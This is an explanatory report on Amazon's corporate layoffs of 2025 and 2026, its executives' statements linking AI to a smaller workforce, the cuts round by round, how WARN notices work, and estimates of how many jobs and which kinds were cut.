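# Amazon's 2026 layoffs, its push for employees to use AI, and its removal of management layers

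## Who works at Amazon, and how did the current job cuts begin?

Amazon is an American technology and retail company, and the second-largest private employer in the world. It announced about 14,000 office job cuts in October 2025 and about 16,000 more in January 2026, and made several smaller cuts in October and December of that year. Over the same period, it reduced its number of managers, pressed its office staff to use artificial intelligence (AI) and spent record sums on data centres. The chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told employees in June 2025 that AI would shrink the office workforce. Amazon's executives have also given other reasons for the cuts, and it is still unclear how much AI contributed to them.

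### Corporate staff and warehouse staff

Amazon's staff fall into two groups. The much larger group stores, packs and delivers goods, mostly for an hourly wage. The other group, corporate employees, works in offices and includes software engineers, managers, recruiters and marketers. Large American companies call a corporate employee who manages nobody an "individual contributor", and some individual contributors are very senior engineers. The layoffs of 2025 and 2026 concern the corporate group.

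At the end of June 2026 Amazon had 1,595,000 full-time and part-time employees, not counting contractors and temporary workers, 3% more than a year earlier. The company's quarterly table doesn't list corporate staff separately, but two press reports from the autumn of 2025, Daily Sabah's *Amazon earnings beat estimates on surging cloud growth* and Entrepreneur's *Amazon Lays Off 14,000 Corporate Staff*, put their number at about 350,000, then a little over a fifth of the total. Most of the other roughly 1.2 million employees work in warehouses. The number of corporate staff is probably below 350,000 now, but subtracting the announced cuts would give only a guess, because Amazon kept hiring for some office jobs throughout.

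The two groups have had opposite fortunes in 2026. In September Amazon's head of worldwide operations announced a pay rise worth more than $1.5 billion, which brought average pay in the core US operations to nearly $24 an hour (Madan, 2026, *Amazon raises minimum starting pay for full-time core operations employees to $20/hour*). A month later the company was planning to hire more than 300,000 people for the holiday season, 20% more than the year before (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon plans record 300k holiday hires as the rest of retail pulls back*).

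Amazon's own headcount figures show how easily the corporate cuts disappear inside the larger total:

| End of | Employees | Large corporate cuts announced that quarter |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 1,560,000 | none |
| June 2025 | 1,546,000 | none |
| September 2025 | 1,578,000 | none |
| December 2025 | 1,576,000 | about 14,000 (October) |
| March 2026 | 1,575,000 | about 16,000 (January) |
| June 2026 | 1,595,000 | none |

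Amazon's total headcount is a poor guide to what is happening in its offices. It fell by only 3,000 between the end of September 2025 and the end of March 2026, although Amazon announced 30,000 job cuts in that period. Those cuts amount to less than 2% of the workforce, and ordinary warehouse hiring can offset a loss of that size. Most of the US employees who lost their jobs in January also had 90 days to look for another one inside the company, so many of them may still have been on the payroll at the end of March.

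### The divisions that lost staff

Most of the October 2026 cuts were in Stores, the division that runs Amazon's main shopping website, according to Sinkewicz (2026), in *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division*. The Stores teams that lost people included customer service, support for the independent merchants who sell through Amazon, and retail engineering, according to Bishop (2026), in *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit*.

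Devices and Services makes Kindle readers, Echo speakers, tablets and the voice assistant Alexa. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud computing business, rents computing power and storage to other organisations. It brought in $42.2 billion of the company's roughly $200.6 billion in sales in the second quarter of 2026. People Experience and Technology is Amazon's human resources organisation.

Before Amazon gave a breakdown of the October 2025 layoffs, TechRound expected cuts in human resources, operations, Devices and Services, and AWS. EconoTimes' *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (2026) reported that human resources lost staff again in December 2026, along with teams for books, Kindle and Amazon Business. Weak sales don't obviously explain why the cuts were spread across these teams. AWS sales, for example, had grown 20% year over year in the quarter just before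 the October 2025 round.

### The boom in corporate hiring and the cuts of 2022 and 2023

Amazon's rapid hiring in earlier years is a more plausible part of the explanation. Its corporate workforce tripled between 2017 and 2022, according to an India Today report that appears in Outlook Business' *Amazon Beats Street View in Q3 Earnings*. India Today attributed the growth to the pandemic, when customers moved their shopping online and Amazon expanded to serve them. But the period starts well before the pandemic, so some of the growth probably came earlier.

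Jassy became chief executive in 2021, near the peak of this expansion, and soon began to reverse it. By Quartz's count, Amazon cut about 27,000 corporate jobs in late 2022 and early 2023. Generative AI, which produces new text, images or computer code on request, was only then beginning to reach the general public, so Amazon made these cuts before it had AI tools that could plausibly take over the work. Overhiring gives a company a reason to cut jobs regardless of new technology, and that reason may still have applied in 2025.

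### Jassy's memo of June 2025

By the summer of 2025, Jassy had changed how he talked about the size of the corporate workforce. On 17 June he sent employees a memo on generative AI, which Amazon published on its website the same day.

Most of the memo is a survey of products. Jassy described Alexa+, a new version of the voice assistant that can take actions as well as answer questions, and a shopping assistant with tens of millions of users. Nearly half a million independent sellers were using Amazon's AI tools to write product pages or get advice, and more than 50,000 advertisers had used its AI tools in the first quarter of the year. AWS was selling AI chips, models and programming tools to other companies. Internally, Amazon was using AI to help forecast demand, decide where to keep stock and make warehouse robots more efficient, and had rebuilt its customer service chatbot with it. In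 all, Amazon had more than 1,000 generative AI services and applications finished or under way, which Jassy considered a small start.

Jassy wanted to go faster mainly because of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as changing and testing software, with little human direction. Jassy defines them more loosely, as any software that uses AI to do tasks for a user or another system. He expected there to be billions of agents, in every company and every field. At Amazon, he expected them to take on routine work, so that employees could start almost any project from a more advanced point and spend more time on new ideas. He also connected AI with an older ambition to run Amazon like "the world's largest start-up", with lean teams that move quickly.

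Jassy wrote that as agents and other generative AI spread through the company, some existing jobs would need fewer people, while other kinds of work would need more. He found it hard to tell where the balance would eventually settle, but over the next few years he expected that "this will reduce our total corporate workforce", as wide use of AI made the company more efficient.

Jassy was firm that the corporate workforce would shrink, but he gave no number and named no division. He was predicting a net decline, which allows for hiring in some areas if losses elsewhere are larger. The prediction covers only corporate staff, even though Jassy had just credited AI with improvements in the warehouses. In *Andy Jassy is the perfect Amazon CEO*, Del Rey (2025) wrote in Fortune that Jassy had warned employees that AI was coming for their jobs and that they had better embrace it. That is a fair summary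 of the mood, but it leaves out what Jassy said about new kinds of jobs.

Jassy asked employees to embrace AI by learning about it, attending workshops and training sessions, and trying out the tools whenever they could. He also asked them to work out with their teams how to invent faster and "get more done with scrappier teams". He recalled starting at Amazon in 1997 as an assistant product manager, on small teams that achieved a lot without anything like today's tools. Jassy said employees who became fluent in AI and helped to build it at Amazon would be "well-positioned to have high impact". He did not promise that they would keep their jobs, and the memo contains no targets for using AI and no penalties for those who do not.

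Customer service and seller services, two areas where Jassy said AI was already in use, were among those that lost staff in October 2026. The overlap suggests a link, but it does not establish that a chatbot or writing tool took over the work of the people who left.

### The October 2025 round

The first large round of layoffs came four months after the memo. On 27 October 2025, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Amazon was aiming to cut as many as 30,000 corporate jobs. The next day Beth Galetti, who runs human resources, told employees in a message that Amazon published on its website that the corporate workforce would shrink by about 14,000 roles.

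Galetti mainly explained the new cuts as a continuation of Amazon's work to remove management layers, which are the levels of managers between the chief executive and an individual contributor. Jassy had written to staff in 2024 about giving the company a structure that would let it move faster, and teams had been removing layers since then. Galetti wrote that the cuts would also free resources for the company's "biggest bets".

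Galetti then cited AI to explain why a company that was performing well should cut jobs. She called the current generation of AI the most transformative technology since the internet. She said it was letting companies innovate much faster than before, and that Amazon needed a leaner organisation to keep up.

In the June memo, Jassy had predicted that AI would make employees more efficient, so Amazon would need fewer of them. Galetti instead argued that AI had sped up the pace of business, and that a company with fewer managers could respond sooner. Her argument would hold even if AI had not yet taken over any tasks at Amazon. It is also easier to reconcile with what Jassy told analysts two days after the announcement. FoodMarket's *Amazon's Earnings Top Expectations After Layoffs Announced* reported that he denied the cuts were "even really AI-driven, not right now at least".

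The 14,000 roles came to about 4% of corporate staff. Some accounts give a much higher share. TechRound's figure of nearly 10% fits the 30,000 in the Reuters report, not the 14,000 that Amazon announced. FoodMarket reported that 2,303 of the affected employees were in the Seattle area, where Amazon has its headquarters. Outlook Business expected 800 to 1,000 corporate employees in India to lose their jobs, based on a report in The New Indian Express.

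Galetti offered most of those affected 90 days to look for another job at Amazon, with priority over outside candidates, and severance pay and other support if they did not find one. In a letter that December, Senator Gallego of Arizona complained that Amazon had made no firm commitment to keep and retrain workers, and asked the company about the basis for the cuts and their effects (Office of Senator Gallego, 2025).

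### Why the press speaks of 30,000 jobs

Galetti also warned in her October message that Amazon would look for more places to remove layers in 2026, while continuing to hire in important areas. In January, Amazon announced about 16,000 further cuts. News reports, including one from EconoTimes, have since tended to combine the two rounds into a total of roughly 30,000.

There is good reason to treat the October and January cuts as one reduction. In a second message from Amazon (2026), Galetti presented the January cuts as the rest of the same exercise, explaining that many teams had settled their changes in October and others had only now finished. The combined total also matches the number Reuters had reported before either announcement, so Amazon probably had a reduction of about this size in mind from the start. Together, the cuts are somewhat larger than those of 2022 and 2023.

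The combined total of 30,000 may understate the number of jobs cut, however. In October Galetti described the 14,000 as an overall reduction, after cuts in some areas and hiring in others. In January she wrote that the changes would affect about 16,000 roles, and did not say that this number was net of hiring. If she chose her words with care, the October figure is a net change and the January figure is a count of jobs cut. In that case, more than 14,000 people may have lost their jobs in the first round, and the two rounds together would have cut more than 30,000 jobs.

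## Which jobs did Amazon cut in 2026, round by round?

Amazon cut about 16,000 corporate jobs in January 2026 and made at least six small rounds of corporate cuts between March and December. Its filings with Washington state also showed scattered cuts over the summer. The January figure is the only total Amazon volunteered. Other numbers come from unnamed sources or legally required filings, and nobody has published a number for two of the rounds.

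### January: about 16,000 roles

News of the January round got out a day early. On Tuesday 27 January, some employees received a calendar invitation containing a draft email from Colleen Aubrey, a senior vice president at AWS. According to Business Chief's *Why Are 16,000 Job Cuts Happening At Amazon?*, the invitation was titled "Send Project Dawn email", and many people took Project Dawn to be a code name for job cuts. The email soon disappeared, but the BBC saw the invitation.

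Early the next morning, Amazon told about 16,000 corporate employees that they would soon lose their jobs, according to *Amazon lays off 16,000 employees in major reduction of force* (Nickelsburg, 2026). The company posted Beth Galetti's message to all staff on its website the same day. Nickelsburg wrote that this round and the October 2025 cuts together made up the largest layoff in Amazon's history.

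Galetti did not break the figure down by division or country, but she noted that the time people had to look for another job would vary internationally, so the cuts reached beyond the United States. The Deep Dive's *Amazon Cuts More Jobs in Seller Services as Tech Layoffs Surpass 45,000* (2026) listed AWS, retail, human resources and engineering teams among those affected. Human Resources Director's *Amazon job cuts hit HR, books and Kindle units in latest layoffs* (2026) instead listed retail, artificial general intelligence and devices. Those three areas all had small rounds of cuts later in the year, so the second list may combine the January cuts with later ones.

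In her message, Galetti anticipated that employees would ask whether broad layoffs every few months were "a new rhythm", and answered, "That's not our plan." She added that every team would keep evaluating its speed, ownership of its work and capacity to invent, and would "make adjustments as appropriate". Her reassurance therefore covered company-wide layoffs but left individual teams free to make smaller cuts. Amazon has kept to it in that narrow sense, with no second company-wide cut in 2026. But it made small rounds of cuts about every ten weeks from March to early October, and then three more within eight weeks.

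The January cuts made news again in the spring, when they took effect. Federal or state law requires US employers to give advance warning of large layoffs in a WARN notice, named after the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act. Amazon told Washington state in its notices that layoffs would begin on 28 April, 90 days after Galetti's message, according to Dailyfly's *Amazon Files Notice for over 2,000 Job Cuts in Washington State* (2026). TechRepublic's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Thousands Across Multiple States as Fresh Stores Close* (2026) then reported that thousands of people in Washington, California, New York and Maryland had worked their last day.

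Someone who read only the TechRepublic article could easily mistake it for news of a new round. It also covers some people who were probably never part of the 16,000, since it includes grocery workers and staff at Amazon Fresh, the company's supermarket chain, as well as office employees. Dailyfly separates the corporate cuts in Washington from another 401 jobs that Amazon was eliminating by closing sites there.

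### March: the robotics unit

The first small round came five weeks after Galetti's message, in the unit that designs robots and other machinery, mainly for Amazon's warehouses. Amazon confirmed the layoffs on 3 March, after Business Insider reported them. *Amazon cuts more jobs; this time in robotics unit* (Bensinger, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who put the loss at 100 white-collar jobs or more. Outlook Business' *Amazon Lays Off Nearly 100 Employees in Robotics Division as Restructuring Continues*, which relied on Business Insider, gives a figure just below 100. Amazon supplied neither number, and neither article names the countries affected.

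Scott Dresser, the vice president in charge of robotics, told employees the news in an internal message. He called the decision "difficult but necessary" and said that robotics was still a "strategic priority". Amazon said publicly that it regularly reviewed its organisations to make sure that teams were well set up to innovate and deliver for customers.

A cancelled project may partly explain the layoffs. In January Amazon stopped developing Blue Jay, a machine with several robotic arms that could pick up more than one item at a time. It had demonstrated the machine publicly the previous October. Bensinger mentioned the cancellation alongside the layoffs but did not report that it caused them.

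### April and May: a denied rumour and a cut in seller services

In early April, users of Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, claimed that Amazon would cut another 14,000 jobs in May. Some described this as a continuation of Project Dawn. An Amazon spokesperson called the reports "false and not based in fact" (Sharma, 2026, *Amazon Issues Official Statement on May Restructuring Claims*). No cut close to that size followed in May or the rest of the year.

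Amazon did cut some jobs in May, however, in Selling Partner Services, which helps millions of independent merchants join its marketplace, arrange deliveries and manage their accounts. The Deep Dive dated the cuts to a Wednesday, and Shopifreaks' *Amazon cuts more jobs in Selling Partner Services* (2026), published on Wednesday 13 May, dated them to that week, so the most likely date is 13 May.

An Amazon spokesperson told Business Insider that the company had eliminated "a relatively small number of roles" after a recent review. Amazon also gave no figure in a separate statement to Retail Insight Network, a trade publication. No outlet has reported a count from an unnamed source either, so the round could have involved a few dozen people or a few hundred.

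Some of those who lost their jobs posted about it online. The American Bazaar (2026) quoted one user who guessed that Amazon was now "laying off in small batches". The user could base this only on the robotics and seller services cuts, but later events supported the guess.

### May to August: cuts in Washington state and the AGI group

Amazon also cut 57 jobs in Washington state without announcing a round of layoffs, according to a notice the state released early in the summer. It told the employees one after another throughout May and in early June, and their jobs were due to end in August. They worked in various teams, and some were directors or senior managers.

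Amazon spokesperson Brad Glasser told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that a few businesses had each made small changes, "in most cases fewer than five employees per business". Washington requires a notice once an employer lays off more than 50 people in the state within 30 days, and these changes together totaled 57. Because the dates overlap, some of the 57 may have worked in Selling Partner Services and may already be counted in the May round.

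In the next round, on Wednesday 22 July, Amazon cut jobs in its artificial general intelligence (AGI) group. The group develops large AI models and is named after a hypothetical kind of AI that would match or exceed human abilities across the board. *Amazon cuts jobs in its artificial general intelligence group* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that a spokesman confirmed the cuts after an inquiry from Reuters and said that Amazon was "sharpening our focus on the initiatives that matter most for customers".

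Quartz (2026) also reported that Amazon had declined to say how many people were affected. The little that is known about the affected teams comes largely from employees. People working under the vice presidents for AGI data services and AGI information wrote on online forums that they had lost their jobs. eWeek's *Amazon Cuts AGI Jobs While AI Spending Keeps Climbing* (2026) also listed staff in model customization and in post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a large body of data, among those affected.

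The AGI group had changed leaders several times by then. Rohit Prasad, who oversaw it, left at the end of 2025, and David Luan, the head of its AGI Lab, followed in February. In December the group had joined a larger organisation under Peter DeSantis that also designs chips and works on quantum computing. This reorganisation is a plausible reason for the July cuts, since a new leader combining several groups may well drop some projects, but Amazon mentioned only its priorities.

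On 31 August, another notice disclosed 121 more unannounced job cuts in Washington state. Amazon had told these employees between 1 and 29 July, GeekWire reported, and their jobs would end in October. Thirty-two of them worked at a warehouse in Sumner, including warehouse associates, service technicians and safety specialists. KIRO 7's *Amazon laying off 121 Washington employees in Seattle, Bellevue, and Sumner* placed 53 of the others in Bellevue and 35 in Seattle, with one working remotely. The notice therefore covers at most 89 corporate jobs.

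Glasser said teams regularly reviewed their structures and sometimes found that "certain roles are no longer necessary". He did not link the 121 jobs to a particular round. The notice may include some of the AGI cuts, because the July dates include the day of those cuts and the Bellevue employees included applied scientists.

### 7 October: Stores

The autumn rounds began on Wednesday 7 October with the largest cut since January. Reuters' *Amazon Makes Fresh Job Cuts, Mainly in Retail Division* (2026) described it as the latest in "a series of small reductions". Amazon confirmed cutting what it called a small number of jobs, primarily in Stores. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that fewer than 1,000 white-collar workers had lost their jobs. They included people in the United States, India and Britain. This is the only small round of 2026 for which the press has named countries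 outside the US.

Business Insider first reported the story. Some of the employees contacted Reuters and shared Slack posts in which Amazon staff were discussing the news. The posts suggested that several parts of Stores had lost staff, including selling partner services, where Amazon had already cut jobs in May.

The cuts coincided with Prime Big Deal Days, a two-day sale for Prime subscribers and one of Amazon's busiest shopping events. Amazon told The Seattle Times that it had adjusted parts of the Stores business because "this structure will better enable us to deliver on our priorities".

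The figure for this round, "fewer than 1,000", is only an upper limit and could mean 400 jobs or 950. Some headlines changed it to "nearly 1,000", and by the end of the month a Reuters story on the next round gave it as "about 1,000". Nothing in the published reports supports the change. "Hundreds", the word used in KIRO 7's *Amazon layoffs hit hundreds in retail; Seattle impact unclear* (2026), is safer.

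A state notice in November listing 95 jobs in Washington added to the confusion, and local news outlets had to establish whether Amazon was making new cuts. *Filing* (Bishop, 2026) reports that a company spokesperson confirmed the jobs were part of the retail cuts already reported.

The dates in the notice don't quite fit that account. KIRO 7's *Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees* (2026) reported that, according to Amazon, the employees had received at least 90 days' warning and the first of them would leave on 7 December. If both statements are correct, Amazon had told some of the 95 by 8 September, a month before the October round became public. Either the reduction in Stores began quietly in September, or the spokesperson was grouping some separate, smaller cuts with it.

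### 28 October: Devices and Services

Amazon laid off people in Devices and Services on Wednesday 28 October, three weeks after the Stores cuts. *Amazon cuts more jobs, in devices unit, after flurry of product rollouts* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Tuoi Tre News, cites a person familiar with the matter as saying the cuts affected no more than 250 people, mostly in software development. Amazon confirmed the cuts after Reuters asked, and again said they affected "a small number of roles".

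The affected employees received text messages and emails early in the morning, which Reuters described as the company's custom. In one message, Cherie Robinson, a human resources vice president for the division, wrote that the cuts followed "a thorough review of our structure". A spokesperson told Reuters that the cuts would help Amazon work more efficiently and "better align with our product roadmap".

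The division had spent the previous several weeks launching products, including new Kindle readers and tablets, and on the day of the layoffs Amazon announced an alarm clock and a photo frame that use Alexa. Development teams often have less to do once a product is finished, so the layoffs may have come then because a product cycle had ended. The spokesperson's remark about the roadmap is consistent with that explanation but too vague to confirm it.

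### 1 December: Stores and human resources

As of 5 December, the most recent round was on Tuesday 1 December, during re:Invent, the annual AWS conference in Las Vegas. Reuters reported job losses in books, Kindle, human resources and Amazon Business, which sells supplies to companies and other organisations. *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units* (Betz, 2026) lists the same four units.

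GeekWire, as quoted by EconoTimes, named only two organisations, Stores and People Experience and Technology. The two accounts probably describe the same cuts at different levels of detail, with the books and Amazon Business teams counted as part of Stores. If so, the Kindle employees more likely worked on selling e-books than on the reading devices, which belong to Devices and Services.

There are three different figures for the size of the round:

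- Reuters reported fewer than 1,000 workers, on the word of a person familiar with the matter.
- GeekWire described it as a few hundred employees.
- James (2026), in *Amazon retail division sees job cuts, again*, reported about 300 roles in Stores and noted that human resources had lost jobs too.

A total in the hundreds, well short of 1,000, would fit all of these figures. The main unknowns are how many human resources jobs were cut and how the cuts were split between countries.

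Amazon confirmed the layoffs to Reuters only after the news agency asked, according to Human Resources Director. The next day Glasser told KIRO 7 that most of the cuts were in retail, e-commerce and human resources, but would not give an exact number. He described the cuts as "a relatively small number of roles", the phrase the company had used in May. His explanation repeated the October sentence about structure and priorities almost word for word.

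### One announcement and many confirmations

In January, every employee could read the same message on the same day, with the approximate number of job cuts and a statement about what might come next. The leaked invitation revealed the cuts earlier than Amazon had planned, but the company still announced them publicly. Amazon did not begin any of the later rounds with a public announcement.

| Date of cuts | Where | Figure from Amazon | Figure from other sources | How the cuts became public |
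|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | Across the company | About 16,000 | None needed | Galetti's message, after a leak |
| 3 March | Robotics | None | About 100 | Business Insider |
| Probably 13 May | Selling Partner Services | None | None | Business Insider |
| May to early June | Various teams in Washington state | 57 | None needed | State notice |
| 22 July | AGI group | None | None | Employees' posts and press reports |
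| July | Various teams and a warehouse in Washington state | 121 | None needed | State notice, 31 August |
| 7 October | Mainly Stores | None | Fewer than 1,000 | Business Insider |
| 28 October | Devices and Services | None | No more than 250 | Reuters |
| 1 December | Stores and human resources | None | From a few hundred to fewer than 1,000 | Press reports |

When reporters asked about a small round, Amazon normally confirmed it, named the part of the company involved, and described the number of people affected as small. That description gives little idea of a round's size, because Amazon used it both for the devices cuts, which affected at most 250 people, and for the Stores cuts, which may have affected several times as many. Either number is small next to a corporate workforce of more than 300,000.

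Amazon gave exact figures only where the law required them, so the table probably omits some small cuts made in 2026. The 57 job cuts in Washington became public because they exceeded the state's reporting threshold of 50 within 30 days. Amazon has corporate employees in many other places, where scattered cuts could easily have gone unreported.

With the small rounds, employees had less warning about where the next cut would fall. The head of robotics sent a message to that unit, and human resources sent one to employees in devices. Employees elsewhere had to piece events together from Slack, forums and the news, which helps explain why a false rumour of 14,000 cuts could spread in April.

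Amazon may have preferred small rounds because they attract less attention, or it may have let each team reorganise when it was ready, as Galetti had said teams would. The 57 Washington cuts look like team-by-team reorganisation, with many managers each removing a handful of jobs over five or six weeks. The Stores round of 7 October is harder to explain that way because it reached hundreds of people in three countries and several departments at about the same time. That takes central planning, so Amazon would have known the total. It chose not to publish it, although it had published a total in January.

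## How many jobs is that in total, and what kinds of jobs were they?

Amazon has probably cut between 17,000 and 18,000 corporate jobs in 2026. The company doesn't publish a running total, so this is an estimate based on one approximate number from Amazon, several upper limits from unnamed sources and a few state notices. In Washington state, which has the most detailed public records, software engineers were the largest group to lose their jobs in January.

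### Where the figure of 17,250 comes from

By late October, news reports put the year's total at roughly 17,250 jobs. Free Press Journal's *How Many Employees Has Amazon Laid Off This Year?* (2026) lists 16,000 in January, 1,000 in Stores in early October and 250 in Devices and Services on 28 October. The newspaper called this total a minimum because it might omit smaller cuts. It does omit several, including those in robotics, seller services and the AGI group.

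But two of the three numbers are upper limits. Reuters' sources gave them as fewer than 1,000 jobs in Stores and no more than 250 in devices. Kanchwala's *Amazon Lays Off About 250 Employees In Devices & Services Unit*, in the same newspaper, also gave the devices number as "up to 250", but the newspaper's tally then changed it to "around 250".

The total is at least 17,250 only if the missing cuts outnumber the jobs that rounding up added. If Amazon actually cut 600 jobs in Stores and 200 in devices, for example, the sum would be 450 too high. The missing cuts with a published count come to about 250 at most: roughly 100 in robotics, 57 across Washington in May and June, and up to 89 corporate jobs in the state's August notice. Seller services and the AGI group, for which there is no count, would need to have lost at least 200 jobs between them to make up the difference, which is possible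 but unconfirmed. The January figure is also approximate, and an error of a few hundred there would outweigh all the small cuts with a known size.

The Free Press Journal article also lists another round of fewer than 1,000 jobs "earlier this year", which would bring the sum of its items to 18,250. The description matches the October cuts in Stores and no other round before that date, so the article probably lists those cuts twice but counts them only once in its total.

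The article also cites RationalFX, which tracks technology layoffs and had counted 16,600 job cuts at Amazon by June, 600 more than the January figure. The robotics cuts and the 57 in Washington account for fewer than 160 of those 600. The others may have been in seller services. RationalFX may also have included people outside the corporate workforce, such as the roughly 400 Washington workers who, according to GeekWire, lost their jobs because Amazon was closing its Go and Fresh shops.

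### The December cuts and the figure of 30,000

The cuts of 1 December affected fewer than 1,000 people, so the four rounds together affected fewer than 18,250. If Amazon cut about 500 jobs in each of the two Stores rounds and 200 in devices, and the smaller cuts came to a few hundred, the total for the year would be about 17,500.

The better-known figure of 30,000 layoffs covers October 2025 and January 2026, so adding it to a 2026 total would count the January cuts twice.

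| Total | Rounds included |
|---|---|
| About 17,250 | January, 7 October and 28 October 2026 |
| Less than 18,250 | January, 7 October, 28 October and 1 December 2026 |
| About 30,000 | October 2025 and January 2026 |
| Less than 32,250 | All five |

### When Amazon has to report a layoff

WARN notices are the main public way to check these totals. The federal rules, in eCFR's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification* (1989), apply to employers with at least 100 employees, not counting part-timers. Before a mass layoff, the employer must give 60 days' written notice to the affected workers (or their union), the state and the local government.

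A mass layoff occurs when at least 50 people, making up at least 33% of the staff at a single site, lose their jobs within 30 days. The 33% condition does not apply if 500 or more people lose their jobs. Employers must also add up smaller cuts at a site over 90 days, unless they can show that the cuts had separate causes. Closing a site or a whole unit within it requires a notice if at least 50 people lose their jobs.

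A company with large offices can cut many jobs without reaching these thresholds. Losses at separate sites are not added together, as the Congressional Research Service's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act* explains. In October 2025 Amazon cut about 361 jobs at its Doppler building in Seattle, more than at any other site in the state, according to Axios' *Seattle braces as Amazon cuts 2,300 jobs locally* (2025). If Doppler counted as its own site, federal law would have required a notice only if about 1,100 people or fewer worked there. But neighbouring buildings can count as one site, and Amazon cut nearly 600 jobs across four other Seattle towers, so it may have passed the threshold of 500.

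Washington now has a stricter law of its own, with no 33% condition. The governor signed it in May 2025, according to *Washington Enacts Mini-WARN Act Requiring Notice Before Certain Layoffs and Closures* (Clark, Kaldor and colleagues, 2025), and it took effect that July. The Washington Employment Security Department's *When Washington's version of the WARN Act applies* gives the threshold as 50 full-time workers within 30 days "at a single site of employment". But *Washington Requires Notice Before Certain Layoffs* (2025), from the payroll company ADP, says a mass layoff may span several sites.

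Amazon's filings fit the broader reading. The August notice listed 121 jobs, but the largest group in any one building was 49, according to Schlosser (2026), in *Amazon lays off 121 workers across corporate and fulfillment jobs*. But Amazon may just have been cautious, since the state advises employers to report a layoff if in doubt and does not penalise unnecessary notices.

### What the notices miss

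Federal notices do not cover job losses at foreign sites, so they omit anyone Amazon laid off in India or Britain. They also omit cuts in the United States that are too small or too scattered to require a notice.

These gaps are large even for big layoffs. *Amazon's Massive Layoffs Hit Mid-Level Software Engineers The Most* (Kumaresan, 2025) reports that CNBC found about 4,700 jobs in notices from Washington, California, New York and New Jersey after the October 2025 announcement, about a third of the 14,000. The remaining jobs were in other states, abroad, or in places where Amazon did not have to file.

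The federal government doesn't collect the notices centrally either. When government auditors tried to match 5,349 notices to actual layoffs in 2003, they could match only 717, or 13%, the Congressional Research Service reported. They also found 1,257 layoffs and closures that appeared to need a notice but had none. The audit is old and covered employers in general, so it is weak evidence about Amazon, but it is a good reason not to treat the notices as a complete count of layoffs.

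Notices can also appear weeks after the news. Dailyfly's *Nearly 2,200 Seattle-area jobs included in latest round of Amazon corporate layoffs* quotes Amazon as saying it gives employees at least 90 days' warning, while the law requires 60, so Amazon can tell staff some time before it tells the state. Amazon dated its January notice in Washington 30 January, two days after Galetti's message, but the notice it linked to the October cuts in Stores did not reach the state until 2 November.

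### How the same job gets counted twice

That November notice listed 95 jobs in Seattle, Bellevue, Redmond, Sumner and Pasco, including some remote ones. Bishop reported that Amazon counted them as part of the October round, so adding them to a count of 1,000 jobs for Stores would count the same people twice. KIRO 7 reported that the jobs are due to end between 7 December and 25 January, so they could easily be in the news again.

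Websites that compile notices automatically can make larger errors. WARNTracker's *Amazon Layoffs* (2026) lists 4,606 job cuts in Washington on 26 January 2026. That is exactly twice the 2,303 Amazon reported for the state in October 2025, and the date is exactly 90 days after Amazon announced the October cuts. The website probably counted the October notice twice and listed it under the date the layoffs took effect. Amazon's actual notice for the January 2026 round came four days later and covered 2,198 jobs in the state.

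### Which occupations lost jobs

Washington State requires employers to list job titles in layoff notices, which it publishes without employees' names. Amazon's notice for the January round is therefore the best evidence of what kinds of jobs it cut in 2026.

Software development jobs were the largest share of the 2,198 cut, according to GeekWire's review of the list. Amazon also cut many jobs in engineering management, programme management and technical product work. More than half of the cuts were in the main product and engineering organisations. The rest were in sales, marketing, human resources, design, data analysis, quality testing and other support work.

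The cuts reached every level of seniority. CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Software Developers, Engineers, Directors And Managers In Washington* reports that Amazon cut hundreds of jobs across the three main grades of software engineer, from junior to senior. Amazon also cut economists, research scientists, dozens of assistants, and directors of finance, software development, research science and design.

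By GeekWire's count, software engineers held more than 600 of the 2,303 jobs on the October 2025 list, just over a quarter. The list also included lawyers, tax specialists, advertising sales staff and the games division, groups that barely appear in the January list. This may be because support departments settled their plans before the engineering organisations did, which would fit Galetti's account of one exercise in two stages.

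Nobody has published the share of managers in the January cuts, though GeekWire noticed a significant number of "Manager III" and "Senior Manager" titles in software and product teams. The nearest figure is from the earlier round, when Asianet Newsable counted about 500 managers among the 2,303 jobs cut in Washington, or 22%.

Even that number is hard to interpret, because you can't tell from a job title whether someone supervises anybody. Product managers and programme managers often have no staff, and CRN grouped both with other "managing roles". A count based on the word "manager" could therefore be well above the number of people who supervise staff. We would also need to know how many managers Amazon had before the cuts to tell whether it cut them more heavily than other employees.

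The same problem affects the figures for software engineers. A technology company employs many of them, so they could lose the most jobs even if they were no more likely than their colleagues to be laid off. The notices don't include the number of staff who remained.

Washington had about 14% of the January job losses, which is in proportion to its share of Amazon's corporate workforce. The Seattle region has more than 50,000 corporate employees, and Amazon employed roughly 350,000 in total in 2025. But the mix of jobs near the headquarters may differ from the mix elsewhere, and the notice doesn't cover the other 86% of the job losses.

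Fewer details are available about the later cuts. The devices round mostly affected software developers, and the August notice in Washington covered jobs ranging from entry-level software engineer to vice president in the legal department, according to Schlosser.

### Jobs cut and the change in headcount

A count of jobs cut is a gross figure, while the change in headcount is the number of people who join minus the number who leave for any reason, including resignation and retirement. Amazon can cut 1,000 jobs and hire 1,000 people for different work in the same quarter without changing its headcount.

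Some of the people covered by a WARN notice also never leave. Amazon said in its January filing that anyone who found another job inside the company before their last day would not be laid off. Such a transfer changes headcount only if the new job would otherwise have gone to an outsider or stayed empty.

Amazon must have its own estimate of the gross number of job cuts. It set aside $1.8 billion for severance in the third quarter of 2025, mainly for planned job cuts, EcommerceBytes (2025) reported. That quarter ended four weeks before the October announcement. The money comes to about $129,000 each for 14,000 people, or $60,000 each for 30,000. Both amounts are plausible for well-paid office staff, so we can't tell from the charge how many jobs Amazon planned to cut.

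Cuts of this size don't show in Amazon's total headcount. At the end of June 2026, when the last Washington employees laid off in January were due to leave, Amazon had 17,000 more employees than in September 2025. If all 30,000 announced cuts had taken effect by then, the company must have added a net total of about 47,000 other jobs, most of them probably in warehouses and delivery.

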